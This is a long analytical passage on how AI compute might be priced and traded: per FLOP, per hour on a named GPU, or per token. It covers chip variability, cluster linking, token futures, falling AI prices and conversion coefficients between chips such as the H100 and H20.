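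Buyers can take advantage of these differences when each chip has its own price. According to *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), the H20 offers 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800, while the H800 offers 2.3 times as many FLOP per dollar as the H20. The paper's system for running large models uses H20s for the memory-limited parts of the work and a cheaper chip, the L40S, for the parts limited by arithmetic. In tests, this combination did up to 1.86 times as much work per dollar as the better of two existing systems running on H20s alone, although software improvements contributed to the gain. The engineers needed to know the job, the chips' specifications and their prices, but they didn't need an exchange rate between the chips.

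### The falling price of a FLOP

An index of "the price of a FLOP" would also depend on the numerical precision of the FLOPs it counted. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the purchase price of data-centre GPUs per trillion FLOP per second. It fell by about 30% a year at FP16, and by about 41% a year at the lowest precision each chip supports. The second rate is faster because new chips keep adding formats with fewer bits.

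Arithmetic speed that costs $100 today would cost about $17 after five years at the first rate and $7 at the second. A lender who had accepted GPUs as collateral would want to know which figure to use, and a customer whose model doesn't work at lower precision could not get the $7 price. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a well-known description of Nvidia's progress, for mixing precisions in this way. They calculate that the mixing nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

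Customers who mainly need memory bandwidth have gained much less. For the fastest Nvidia chip of each year from 2007 to 2025, bandwidth per dollar of launch price rose by only 5.6% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. At that rate, $100 worth of bandwidth would still cost $76 after five years. A futures contract on the price of a FLOP would therefore be a poor hedge for a company that mostly generates text for users, since its costs could stay almost flat while that price fell sharply.

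The same trend makes it harder to set a conversion rate between old and new chips. Among those top chips, FP16 speed per unit of bandwidth grew by about 30% a year, so speed and bandwidth have not increased in proportion from one generation to the next. A conversion rate based on FLOP would overstate the newer chip's value for any job limited by memory, and the error would grow with the age gap between the chips.

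### Where counting FLOP works

FLOP counts are still useful when nobody has to exchange one machine's hours for another's, such as when estimating the size of a training run. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token of training text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is the same whether the developer uses H100s, B200s or a mixture.

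Legislators have used such counts to decide which models the law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the obligations for these models took effect in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the example is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set a 10²⁶ threshold for reporting training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

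These laws can work with estimates that are too rough for a market. Training runs range over many powers of ten, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two will still put most models on the correct side of the threshold. A price that is wrong by a factor of two would cause one of the parties a large loss. The regulator also doesn't care how long the run took or what it cost, but the developer does. If the H100s in the example achieve 50% of their peak speed, the run takes about 20 million GPU-hours. At 30%, it takes about 34 million. At $2.50 an hour, the difference is about $34 million for the same number of FLOP.

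A threshold works less well when it applies to a chip instead of a training run. US export rules have relied on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each number. FP16 and FP8 get nearly the same score, because 990 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 are almost equal. The H200 is about nine times over the limit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But the measure leaves out memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could design the H20, which met the limit but generated text faster than the banned H100. *The H20 Problem* urged the government to extend the controls to inference chips, and by December 2025 exporting the H20 to China required a licence.

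A FLOP rating, like one line of an oil cargo's laboratory report, describes only one property of a machine, and a renter also needs to know its memory bandwidth, memory size and interconnect. Combining these properties into a single unit requires deciding how much weight to give each one. McDougall and colleagues tried to price them together and concluded that "there is no weight-free price over a vector". Naming the chip in the contract avoids that decision, because every H100 of the same version has the same rated arithmetic speed, memory and interconnect.

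## An hour on a named chip as the unit

Most rental prices for compute are already quoted per hour on a named chip. The name has to be exact, because Nvidia sells the H100 in several versions. The SXM version sits on a board that links eight GPUs directly. The PCIe version plugs into a standard server slot and has slower memory. If a contract specified only "H100", sellers would deliver whichever version was cheaper. Hours on the same version can still differ because of the individual chip, the machine and network around it, its location, its reliability and the length of the rental.

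### Chips of the same model

Chips vary slightly when they leave the factory. Some need more power than others to run at the same speed, and because every chip has a power limit, those slow down sooner. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured the effect at five large computing centres, using more than 18,800 hours of data. The GPUs within each cluster were nominally identical, but their performance varied by 8% on average and by 22% at most. A few outliers were up to 1.5 times slower than the median GPU.

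Discussions of the H100 often cite a larger gap, 34.5%. Social Capital's *Trading AI Compute* attributes it to a study that ran the same workload on 3,500 GPUs at 11 providers. The figure is second-hand, and it is the largest gap the study found, not a typical one. It probably includes differences between providers in cooling, software and perhaps chip version. The 2022 figures are older but better evidence about the chips themselves, because they compare GPUs within one cluster.

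Someone who rents one GPU at $2.50 an hour loses about 20 cents an hour if it is 8% slow. The risk is greater for a large training run, where every GPU has to wait for the slowest. If one GPU in 100 is badly slow, a machine with eight GPUs has an 8% chance of containing at least one slow GPU. For 64 GPUs the chance is 47%, and for 1,000 it is almost certain.

According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), a GPU's speed relative to its neighbours is consistent over time, so an operator has to test each one only once. A contract could therefore address differences in speed fairly easily by requiring a minimum score on a published test. Without that requirement, a provider could keep its fast chips for important customers and rent the slow ones to other customers.

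### The machine and the network

The equipment and software around the chip can matter as much as the chip. Nvidia routinely finds that its partners' clusters train models 8% to 12% more slowly than its own reference design, with identical systems and the same workload. The cause is often several settings that each reduce training speed by a few percent. Five settings that each reduce it by 2% together reduce it by almost 10%.

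On larger systems, the network matters most. *Unmasking Performance Variability in GPU Codes on Supercomputers* (2025) ran the same programs repeatedly on two supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier, and found that network performance was the main reason running times varied. A January 2026 analysis in SiliconANGLE concluded that the system around the GPU now matters more than the GPU itself, but it relied on a benchmark from Silicon Data, which sells such measurements and so has an interest in that conclusion.

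The differences can be basic. To test the marketplace GPU.net, which resells other companies' machines, Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *GPU.net* rented one machine in North America and one in Australia. Only one had the software drivers that a GPU needs. *Design Your Own Compute Market*, workshop notes from SF Compute, which runs a market for GPU time, lists other differences between clusters, including processors, storage and internet bandwidth.

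### Location and data rules

Customers can use a distant machine over the internet, but they may have to move their data there first. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes more than nine days to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Users of a chatbot or voice assistant also notice the delay if the machine is on another continent. European Union law restricts sending personal data abroad, so a hospital in Germany may be unable to use a cheap GPU in Texas.

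Prices for the same chip therefore vary by region even within one company. *SkyNomad* (2026) describes software that moves a job between regions to find cheap interruptible GPUs. In a test on data from Google's H100s, a simpler rule that always chose the region with the best availability never chose the cheapest one. Only customers who can move their jobs between regions can take advantage of such differences, and their doing so should tend to narrow them.

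### Reliability

SF Compute estimates in its notes that 10% to 20% of nodes fail during their initial testing and about 10% a year after that. These figures are rough, but they show why reliability matters more to some renters than to others. At 10% a year, a renter with one node has roughly a 90% chance of a year without a failure. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs has 125 nodes, so about one fails every month. Each failure can stop an entire training run, which then has to restart from its last saved state.

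SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds in five tiers, from Platinum down to UnderPerform, on features that most renters care about. The tiers resemble grades of wheat, except that nobody yet has to accept one Gold-rated cloud in place of another. In a later version of the ratings, SemiAnalysis put dollar values on reliability and added them to the rental price to estimate what a cluster really costs, which is closer to how oil traders adjust prices for sulphur.

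### Length of commitment

The price of an hour also depends on how many other hours the customer agrees to buy. In October 2025, the H100 cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on short terms and $1.45 to $1.95 on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis. At the midpoints of those ranges, $2.60 and $1.70, the one-year contract was cheaper only for a customer who would use the GPU for at least 65% of the year. A customer who needed it for three months would have paid more than twice as much in total on the one-year contract, unless they could sublet the remaining time. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that some renters were subletting.

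### Where the range of H100 prices comes from

Social Capital also says that the "identical" H100 rents for $1.79 to $10 an hour across 13 providers, based on published rates from 2025. The $10 figure appears to be Oracle's list price, which is also the highest in an August 2026 comparison of 13 providers by the website Keenable. Keenable separates each provider's standard price from the lowest price it offers on special terms, and its sources were published over ten months. A range that mixes these kinds of price compares different products, and possibly different dates.

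The prices below are 2026 list prices for some of those products, per GPU-hour on demand. Most come from IntuitionLabs. The price for a single GPU at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, comes from *AquiLLM* (2026), and the Google A3 Mega price comes from AIMultiple, which compares technology products.

| What the customer rents | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| One H100 at RunPod | $3.29 |
| One H100 at Lambda | $3.99 |
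| Eight H100s in one machine at CoreWeave | $6.16 |
| Eight H100s in one machine at Amazon | $6.88 |
| One H100 at Azure | $6.98 |
| Eight H100s in one machine at Google (A3 Standard) | $11.06 |
| Eight H100s in one machine at Azure | $12.29 |
| Eight H100s in one machine at Google (A3 Mega) | $14.19 |

Azure charges 76% more per GPU for eight H100s in one machine than for one on its own, although the single GPU is a different version of the chip. Google charges 28% more for A3 Mega than for A3 Standard, mainly because its network is faster. Neither gap can be due to the provider's brand or customer support, since each is between two prices from the same company.

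Much of the rest of the range probably reflects the type of provider. *AquiLLM* found that in September 2026 specialist clouds listed the H100 at about $2 to $3.50 and hyperscalers at about $7 to $11. Hyperscalers offer many other services, and a company that already keeps its data with one may pay more to avoid moving. However, SemiAnalysis warns that posted prices are a poor guide to what large customers negotiate. The range in listed prices is therefore weak evidence of how much the value of an H100-hour varies.

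### Why 1,000 linked H100s are not 1,000 separate ones

Two barrels of oil are worth about twice as much as one, but the value of GPU-hours doesn't scale this way, because some jobs need many GPUs that can exchange data quickly. According to SF Compute's notes, 1,000 H100s in one cluster have a different value from one H100 in each of 1,000 clusters.

In a simplified example, a developer trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 4 million tokens at each step. A step takes 72 quadrillion FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed need 0.18 seconds for this. The GPUs must then combine their results before the next step. The results come to 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each GPU sends about twice that amount with the usual method.

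| | Arithmetic per step | Exchange per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in one cluster, 50 GB per second each | 0.18 s | 0.24 s | 0.42 s |
| 1,000 H100s in separate places, 0.125 GB per second each | 0.18 s | 96 s | 96 s |
| Eight H100s in one machine | 23 s | Under 0.1 s | 23 s |

The 1,000 separate GPUs are more than 200 times slower than the 1,000 linked ones. They are also four times slower than a single machine with eight GPUs, and would cost 125 times as much at the same hourly price per GPU. Some training methods exchange results less often, which would narrow the gap. But a larger model could exceed the memory of a single GPU. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80.

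All the GPUs in a training run also typically need to be identical, according to the customer at a drug developer in Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices for ML training*. The drug developer reserves these GPUs in advance, with fast network links.

For some other jobs, hours on separate GPUs can simply be added together. If a model fits on one GPU, a company can serve its users from 1,000 separate H100s almost as well as from 1,000 linked ones. Linking therefore has no fixed price, because its value to a customer can range from nothing to the whole value of the rental. A market might have 64 idle GPUs spread across eight cities and still be unable to supply a customer who needs 64 together, which is why some proposals let customers bid for whole packages.

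### How hard it is to rent a large block

In July 2026, Friedman, who writes a newsletter on the finance of computing, argued that GPU rental markets look liquid to a customer renting one machine, but that much of the supply disappears when a customer asks for a usable cluster. A fair amount of evidence supports this. For *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025), researchers tried to rent 256 recent GPUs, in 32 machines of eight, to compare cloud companies. The only GPU available in that quantity on every cloud was the V100, which was three generations old. None of the clouds could supply that many of a newer model.

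In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in eight linked machines. Half the providers it asked were sold out, and most had no GPUs of that generation coming off existing contracts. Nanos and colleagues found that GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, but every attempt to book an SXM version of the H100 or H200 failed, and they eventually got one PCIe H100.

A general shortage partly explains these two cases. At the time, even single machines were hard to find, and some large neoclouds had stopped renting them out. *ShuntServe* (2026) monitored interruptible machines in one Amazon region for six days in March 2026. H100s were available 29% of the time and B200s never were. Availability may have improved since, given the reports of oversupply in late November. On 5 November, AIMultiple found that 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings were marked as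 available, but some of the others had an unknown status.

The rules for large rentals are better evidence that size itself is a problem. Sacra's *On-demand Large GPU Clusters* says that most providers require customers to reserve in advance if they want more than 16 GPUs. Tom's Hardware looked at a listings site for GPU clusters and found three H100 listings with a minimum of 256 GPUs. The large listings required rentals of 12 to 104 weeks. Many sellers don't advertise any price for 256 GPUs for a weekend, so a customer who wants that can't learn much from the price of one GPU-hour.

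### Charging for what a job uses

Two customers who rent the same machine may use it very differently. McDougall and colleagues tested this on a single node with eight B200s. They ran eight language models in 321 combinations of model, prompt length, answer length and number of simultaneous requests. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The other six were mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B.

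They measured arithmetic, memory bandwidth and traffic on the links between GPUs, the same three capacities as in Liu's version of the roofline model. The spread in this table is usage at the 95th percentile divided by usage at the 5th, which leaves out the most extreme jobs.

| Resource | Median use, as a share of peak | Spread between jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.1% | 24.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 16.3% | 45.5 times |
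| Links between GPUs | 0.9% | 32.2 times |

All these jobs would have cost the same per hour. Idle time probably accounts for part of the spread, because jobs that took less than a minute typically kept the machine busy for only 29% of the rental. But the jobs also used different mixes of resources. Among those longer than ten minutes, which almost never left the machine idle, arithmetic use and memory bandwidth use were practically uncorrelated.

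Agora, the system that McDougall and colleagues propose, reads the GPUs' built-in counters about ten times a second and calculates a bill from them:

Bill = T × (0.25 × p + b₁ × u₁ + b₂ × u₂ + b₃ × u₃)

T is the length of the rental in hours and p is the ordinary hourly price of the node. The customer pays a quarter of that price just for occupying the machine. Each u is the customer's average use of one resource, as a share of its peak, and each b is the price of that resource:

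b = 0.75 × p ÷ (3 × average use of the resource by the provider's current customers)

A customer with exactly average use pays the ordinary price. The bill can't exceed 1.5 times the ordinary price, so customers know the worst case in advance.

Suppose a node costs $40 an hour, and the provider's customers on average use 4% of its arithmetic speed, 20% of its memory bandwidth and 2% of its link capacity. The prices for full use of each resource are then $250, $50 and $500 an hour. Two customers each rent the node for ten hours:

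| | Light customer | Heavy customer |
|---|---|---|
| Occupying the node | $10 | $10 |
| Arithmetic | 2% × $250 = $5 | 8% × $250 = $20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 20% × $50 = $10 | 30% × $50 = $15 |
| Links | 1% × $500 = $5 | 5% × $500 = $25 |
| Hourly total | $30 | $70, reduced to the $60 limit |
| Bill for ten hours | $300 | $600 |

At the ordinary price, both would pay $400.

Any such price needs weights. McDougall and colleagues gave each resource a third of the usage charge because weights based on cost would depend on internal data that customers couldn't check. The light customer would pay $325 if memory bandwidth had half the weight and the other two resources a quarter each, or $287.50 if arithmetic had half instead. Apart from the effect of the limit, the provider's total revenue would be the same in each case, so revenue is no reason to prefer one set of weights.

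The bill also depends on the provider's other customers. If they averaged 1% of link capacity instead of 2%, the light customer's charge for links would double, even though the job and the machine stayed the same. Agora could help a provider divide costs among its customers, but two providers' bills would not be in the same unit.

McDougall and colleagues simulated whether providers would gain by switching. They tried many assumptions because no public data show what customers would have been willing to pay. In the 1,197 scenarios with no extra pool of customers waiting for lower prices, the median provider lost 1.8% of its revenue and 32% gained. The result depended mostly on the provider's share of its potential market. Providers that served more than 60% of theirs gained in 10% of cases, and those that served 15% to 30% gained in 86%. When they added scenarios with two or four times as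 many priced-out customers, the median provider gained 18%. These results assume that the provider has idle machines for the new customers, which few had in early 2026.

The 45-fold spread is a weaker objection to the GPU-hour than it looks, because it comes from the customers' jobs and the machine was the same throughout. Hotels similarly sell identical rooms by the night, even though some guests spend little time in them. The study shows that a GPU-hour is a bad measure of work done, but a buyer could still accept one hour on that node in place of another.

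### A narrow specification for small renters

A contract could deal with many of these differences by specifying them. *Could Compute Become a Commodity?*, in the newsletter formvfunction, suggests fixing the chip class, region and uptime level and leaving everything else open. A more detailed contract might be for "one H100 SXM, in an eight-GPU machine in the eastern US, for one month, with a minimum test score".

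An hour on a named chip may be a good enough unit for small renters. In Sacra's *Reserved Capacity Trumps Commodity GPUs*, a customer at a robotics company saw "barely any differentiation" between providers and said that switching takes only a day or two. This is one customer with simple needs, who would still pay for newer chips and guaranteed access, but list prices also suggest that specialist clouds differ little. *AquiLLM* gives a range of $2 to $3.50 among these clouds, so the highest price is 1.75 times the lowest, compared with 5.6 times for the range of $1.79 to $10.

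Large customers are harder to satisfy. CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee argued on a Bloomberg podcast that an H100-hour in one cloud isn't equivalent to an H100-hour in another, because clouds differ in how much useful work they get from the same hardware. Dave Friedman, in *Can Compute Commoditize if it's Not Fungible?*, replies that commodity markets have never needed identical goods. McBee said that CoreWeave builds to Nvidia's reference design. Friedman treats that design as the grade, and the differences in operation as a basis that traders can price separately. He notes that CoreWeave's share price benefits if investors think its service is special, but he accepts that reliability, priority and contract terms aren't yet standardized.

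Each detail in the specification also divides the market. Four chips, three regions, two cluster sizes and four contract lengths make 96 products. With 2,000 rentals a week, each product would average about 21, and many would have almost none. Friedman's approach avoids this by using one busy product as the reference and pricing the others at a premium or discount to it, as oil traders do.

That works only if the premiums are fairly stable. In SemiAnalysis's figures, the gap between the midpoints of the short-term and one-year H100 prices stayed between 75 and 90 cents from July 2025 to January 2026. In February, short-term capacity sold out and the index stopped showing a price for it. The one-year price kept rising, but a customer who needed a machine immediately could not have worked out the price by adding 90 cents to the one-year price.

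A narrow specification is therefore most promising for someone who needs a single GPU or machine when there are some to spare. But many small customers only want a model's answers, which they can buy by the token without choosing a machine.

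## Tokens as the unit

Companies that sell a model's answers by the token choose the hardware themselves and quote a price per million tokens, so customers can compare prices directly. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model with 100 users, an H100 at $2.50 an hour generates 75 million tokens an hour, which works out to 3.3 cents per million. An H20 at $1.25 an hour generates 33 million, or 3.8 cents per million.

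Xing (2026) proposes token futures in *AI Token Futures Market*, arguing that businesses want good answers quickly and don't mind which GPU produced them, so tokens of equal quality from different sellers should be interchangeable enough to trade. The CFTC has also raised tokens as a possible basis for futures. But a million tokens can come from a weak model or a strong one, and the amount of text they contain also varies.

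### How much text a token holds

Every model has a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed list, and developers build their lists differently. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another. Across ten tokenizers, the amount of text per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for numbers and emojis.

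The gaps can be larger outside English. A Ukrainian court decision of 1,000 words comes to about 2,430 tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 3,900 for Qwen 3, according to *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026). At the same price per token, processing the decision with Qwen 3 would cost 60% more. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi text as for the same text in English, while GPT-4o's uses 1.57 times as many.

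A contract could avoid this problem by counting characters, or by converting every model's count into the tokens of one reference model. Either method works only for text that both sides can see.

### Input, output and hidden reasoning

Sellers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for the tokens it writes, because the chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once. They charge even less for cached input, which the model has already processed.

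*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of a multi-step programming task performed by a model. At the list prices of the model Kimi K3, output was 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost, while cached input was 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost. An output token therefore cost about 50 times as much as a cached one, so a contract for "a million tokens" would have to specify the proportion of each type. An index that assumed the common ratio of three input tokens to one output token would fit this task badly, since the task used about 27 input tokens for each output token.

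Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for these tokens as output but often can't read them, so they can't check the count. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. Customers can usually set the model's reasoning effort, and *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats that setting as part of the product.

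### When the cheaper token costs more

For a customer with a set of questions to answer, the useful figure is the average cost of a correct answer:

Cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

*OckBench* (2025) measured the last two quantities for a small and a large model from the same family, Qwen3.5. The prices in this example are invented, with the large model's tokens costing ten times as much:

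| | Small model (9 billion parameters) | Large model (397 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Average tokens per question | 116,200 | 26,200 |
| Cost of 1,000 questions | $23.24 | $52.40 |
| Correct answers | 215 | 675 |
| Cost per correct answer | 10.8 cents | 7.8 cents |

The small model used about 14 times as many tokens per correct answer, so it would be cheaper only if its tokens cost less than a fourteenth as much as the other model's. The customer would also have to find and discard 785 wrong answers. On easy questions that both models get right, the small one could easily be cheaper.

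Smaller reversals happen at real prices. *Switchcraft* (2026) compared Qwen-3.5-9B with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which costs the same per input token and more per output token. Qwen still cost 29% more per query, because its tokenizer split the input into about twice as many tokens and it wrote longer answers.

### The same model from different sellers

Naming the model removes some of these problems, because the tokenizer comes with it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so many companies can sell the same model's tokens. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent identical questions to competing providers of six such models. These are their results for multi-step maths problems:

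| Model | Highest price ÷ lowest | Slowest response ÷ fastest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.9 | 3 | 53% to 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 13 | 56% to 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1 | 56 | 40% to 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2 | 80% to 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 100% |

These question sets were small, so some of the differences in accuracy may be due to chance. In larger tests of 100 to 150 questions each, higher prices went with faster responses in all 21 combinations of model and task, but had almost no relation to accuracy. Some providers run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, but even two providers that advertised the same precision could differ sharply. One provider's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was nearly normal on general knowledge but very poor at multi-step reasoning.

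The 8.8-fold price gap is for a small model that costs only 2.5 to 22 cents per million tokens. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that prices for popular models are closer together. It also found that speed and context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once, varied by provider. A customer with a 300-page document can't use a provider whose limit is 200 pages, however low the price.

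### Xing's token futures

Xing's contract would cover "Standard Inference Tokens", which can come from any model that scores at least 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 67% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These scores match GPT-4 Turbo's in January 2024. Each contract would cover a million tokens, and traders could buy contracts for each of the next six months and four later quarters.

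The contract settles in cash against an index of sellers' prices. Each seller's weight depends on its volume, with a limit of 30%. The index adjusts each price for the quality of the model:

Adjusted price = listed price × (reference score ÷ the model's score)

If the reference score is 80 and a model scores 88, a listed price of $1.10 counts as $1.00. This assumes that a model with a 10% higher score is worth 10% more per token, which is hard to defend. Since no model can score above 100%, a token could count as at most 1.16 standard tokens on MMLU, even if customers would pay ten times the price for it.

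The choice of tests also affects measured prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI models. Removing six tests that models may have seen in training left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but by one method it cut the measured yearly fall in prices from 59% to 32%. Traders could therefore agree on which models were better and still disagree about what a settlement price should be.

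To estimate how useful the futures would be, Xing simulated 10,000 possible paths for the token price from 2026 to 2028. In the model, the price falls by about 30% a year on average, with a small seasonal cycle. Random movements push it off this trend, and half of any gap disappears in about three months. The price also jumps about three times a year, by 10% on average and more often up than down.

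In the main scenario, a company uses futures to cover 85% of its expected purchases. The standard deviation of its costs over 12 months, which measures how much they vary, falls 64%, from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens. Xing reports cuts of 62% to 78% across three scenarios, but the paper's other figures imply 53% to 70%.

A simulation like this works out what follows from its assumptions. It could help an exchange compare contract designs or decide how large a deposit to require from traders, but it can't show that token prices will behave this way or that enough people would trade the contract.

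The benefit also depends on basis risk. The best possible hedge leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the original standard deviation, where ρ is the correlation between changes in the company's own price and changes in the futures price. A correlation of 0.93 gives roughly Xing's 64% cut, while a correlation of 0.5 would give only 13%. The simulation has no data on real companies to estimate this correlation, and the differences between sellers suggest it could be well below 0.93 for some companies.

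Futures on the token price don't protect against using more tokens, either. Suppose a company expects to use 10 billion tokens at $2 per million and buys futures covering all of them at that price. If the price rises to $2.50, the futures pay $5,000, which covers the extra cost of those tokens. But if the company also switches to a model that reasons for longer and uses 15 billion, its bill is $37,500. After the payment from the futures, it still spends $32,500 instead of the planned $20,000.

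"Intelligence futures" would go further by committing sellers to deliver, for example, a billion tokens of GPT-5 quality or 100 hours of expert-level legal analysis at a later date. AI companies could secure income before they built data centres, and customers could fix their budgets. A contract for legal analysis is closer to what the customer wants than a contract for tokens, and the seller would bear the risk that the work takes more tokens than expected. But someone has to decide whether the analysis is expert-level. Xing's benchmark thresholds are crude, but a third party can at least check them.

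### A price that falls 13-fold a year

Any contract for tokens of a fixed quality has to allow for a very fast fall in price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

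The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the overall rate at five- to ten-fold a year. Zhu's main estimate is much lower, at about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no clear fall in the last seven months. Zhu averaged list prices per token across the whole market, whereas Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to answer a question. A customer who always switches to the best deal will see a rate closer to Epoch AI's.

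The estimates lead to very different prices for a long contract. If a million tokens of some fixed quality cost $2 today, later prices at constant rates would be:

| Rate of fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year (Zhu) | $1.20 | $0.72 |
| 4.7-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, for older scores) | $0.43 | $0.09 |
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, overall) | $0.15 | $0.01 |

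A customer who agreed to pay $2 for two years could be paying well over 100 times the market price by the end. Traders would expect prices to fall and set lower prices for later months, but they would have to guess how much lower. Xing assumes a fall of 30% a year, although the paper's figures for GPT-4-level models show a 40-fold fall between early 2023 and early 2025. Xing expects growing demand to slow or reverse the trend. If it doesn't, the contract's minimum price step of one cent could be almost the whole price within two years.

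A contract that names one model avoids most of this fall, because sellers rarely change a model's price. Zhu found that the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. But customers switch to other models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Model makers typically withdrew a model after 16 months, so a two-year contract on it could outlast it. The marketplace grew so fast, though, that leading models still on sale after a year typically earned almost as much as before.

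Token prices are also a poor guide to the price of compute. If better software lets an H100 generate twice as many tokens an hour and each sells for half as much, the owner earns the same. The rent on one-year H100 contracts rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while Epoch AI's measure of AI's cost was falling fast. Token futures might help a company that buys tokens but would do little for one that owns or rents machines.

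### Where a token contract could work

The best candidate is output from a single open-weight model on specified service terms. A contract might cover a million output tokens from a named model at a stated precision, with a minimum speed and context length. An inspector could put the same questions to the seller's copy and a reference copy and compare their accuracy. The inspector would have to repeat the test regularly. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements over 43 days, prices hardly moved, but the cheapest acceptable provider sometimes changed because a provider left, limited its customers' use or got worse.

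Closed models, which only their developers or chosen partners can sell, are less suitable for futures. On OpenRouter, the list price of a closed model changed in fewer than 5% of months, so there is little price risk to hedge. The developer could also move the settlement price by changing its list price.

Tokens don't work as a unit for training, because the developer is buying machine time to make a model and has no answers to sell yet. Developers count the tokens in their training data, but each one takes 50 times as much arithmetic for a model with 400 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. An unreleased model has no market price, and outsiders can't test its quality. A unit that also covers training has to measure machine time, with a rate for converting an hour on one chip into hours on another.

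## Converting different machines into one standard unit

A conversion coefficient states how many standard units an hour on a particular chip counts for. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, describe a Standardized Compute Unit (SCU) equal to one H100 running FP16 calculations for one hour, so the H100 has a coefficient of 1. If another chip has a coefficient of 2, a customer who needs 200 units can rent either 200 hours on H100s or 100 hours on the other chip. A seller with both chips can add them up and quote one price:

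Standard units = hours on chip A × coefficient of A + hours on chip B × coefficient of B

Converting different machines into one unit is simple arithmetic once everyone accepts a conversion coefficient for each chip. But the relative performance of two chips depends on the job, so a single coefficient has to be some kind of average.

### Two sellers and two sets of weights

Suppose a company called North has 60 H100s and 40 H20s, and a company called South has 20 H100s and 100 H20s. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $1.25 for an H20, North charges $200 an hour for all its machines and South charges $175.

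The simplest coefficient for the H20 is its FP16 speed divided by the H100's, which is 0.15. Li and colleagues use a weighted average of five properties instead. They give FP16 speed a weight of 35%, memory size 20%, memory bandwidth 25%, interconnect speed 15% and energy efficiency 5%. With each property as a multiple of the H100's, the H20's coefficient is:

0.35 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 1.20 + 0.25 × 1.19 + 0.15 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.75

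Both choices are defensible. FP16 speed matters most for training, and the five properties give credit for the memory that helps a chip generate text. They produce very different totals:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for all machines, per hour | $200 | $175 |
| Units per hour, by FP16 speed alone | 66 | 35 |
| Price per unit, by FP16 speed alone | $3.03 | $5.00 |
| Units per hour, by five properties | 90 | 95 |
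| Price per unit, by five properties | $2.22 | $1.84 |

Measured by FP16 speed, North has almost twice as much compute as South, at a much lower price per unit. South has slightly more compute and is cheaper per unit when the five properties are used instead. South has the larger total whenever an H20 counts for more than two-thirds of an H100.

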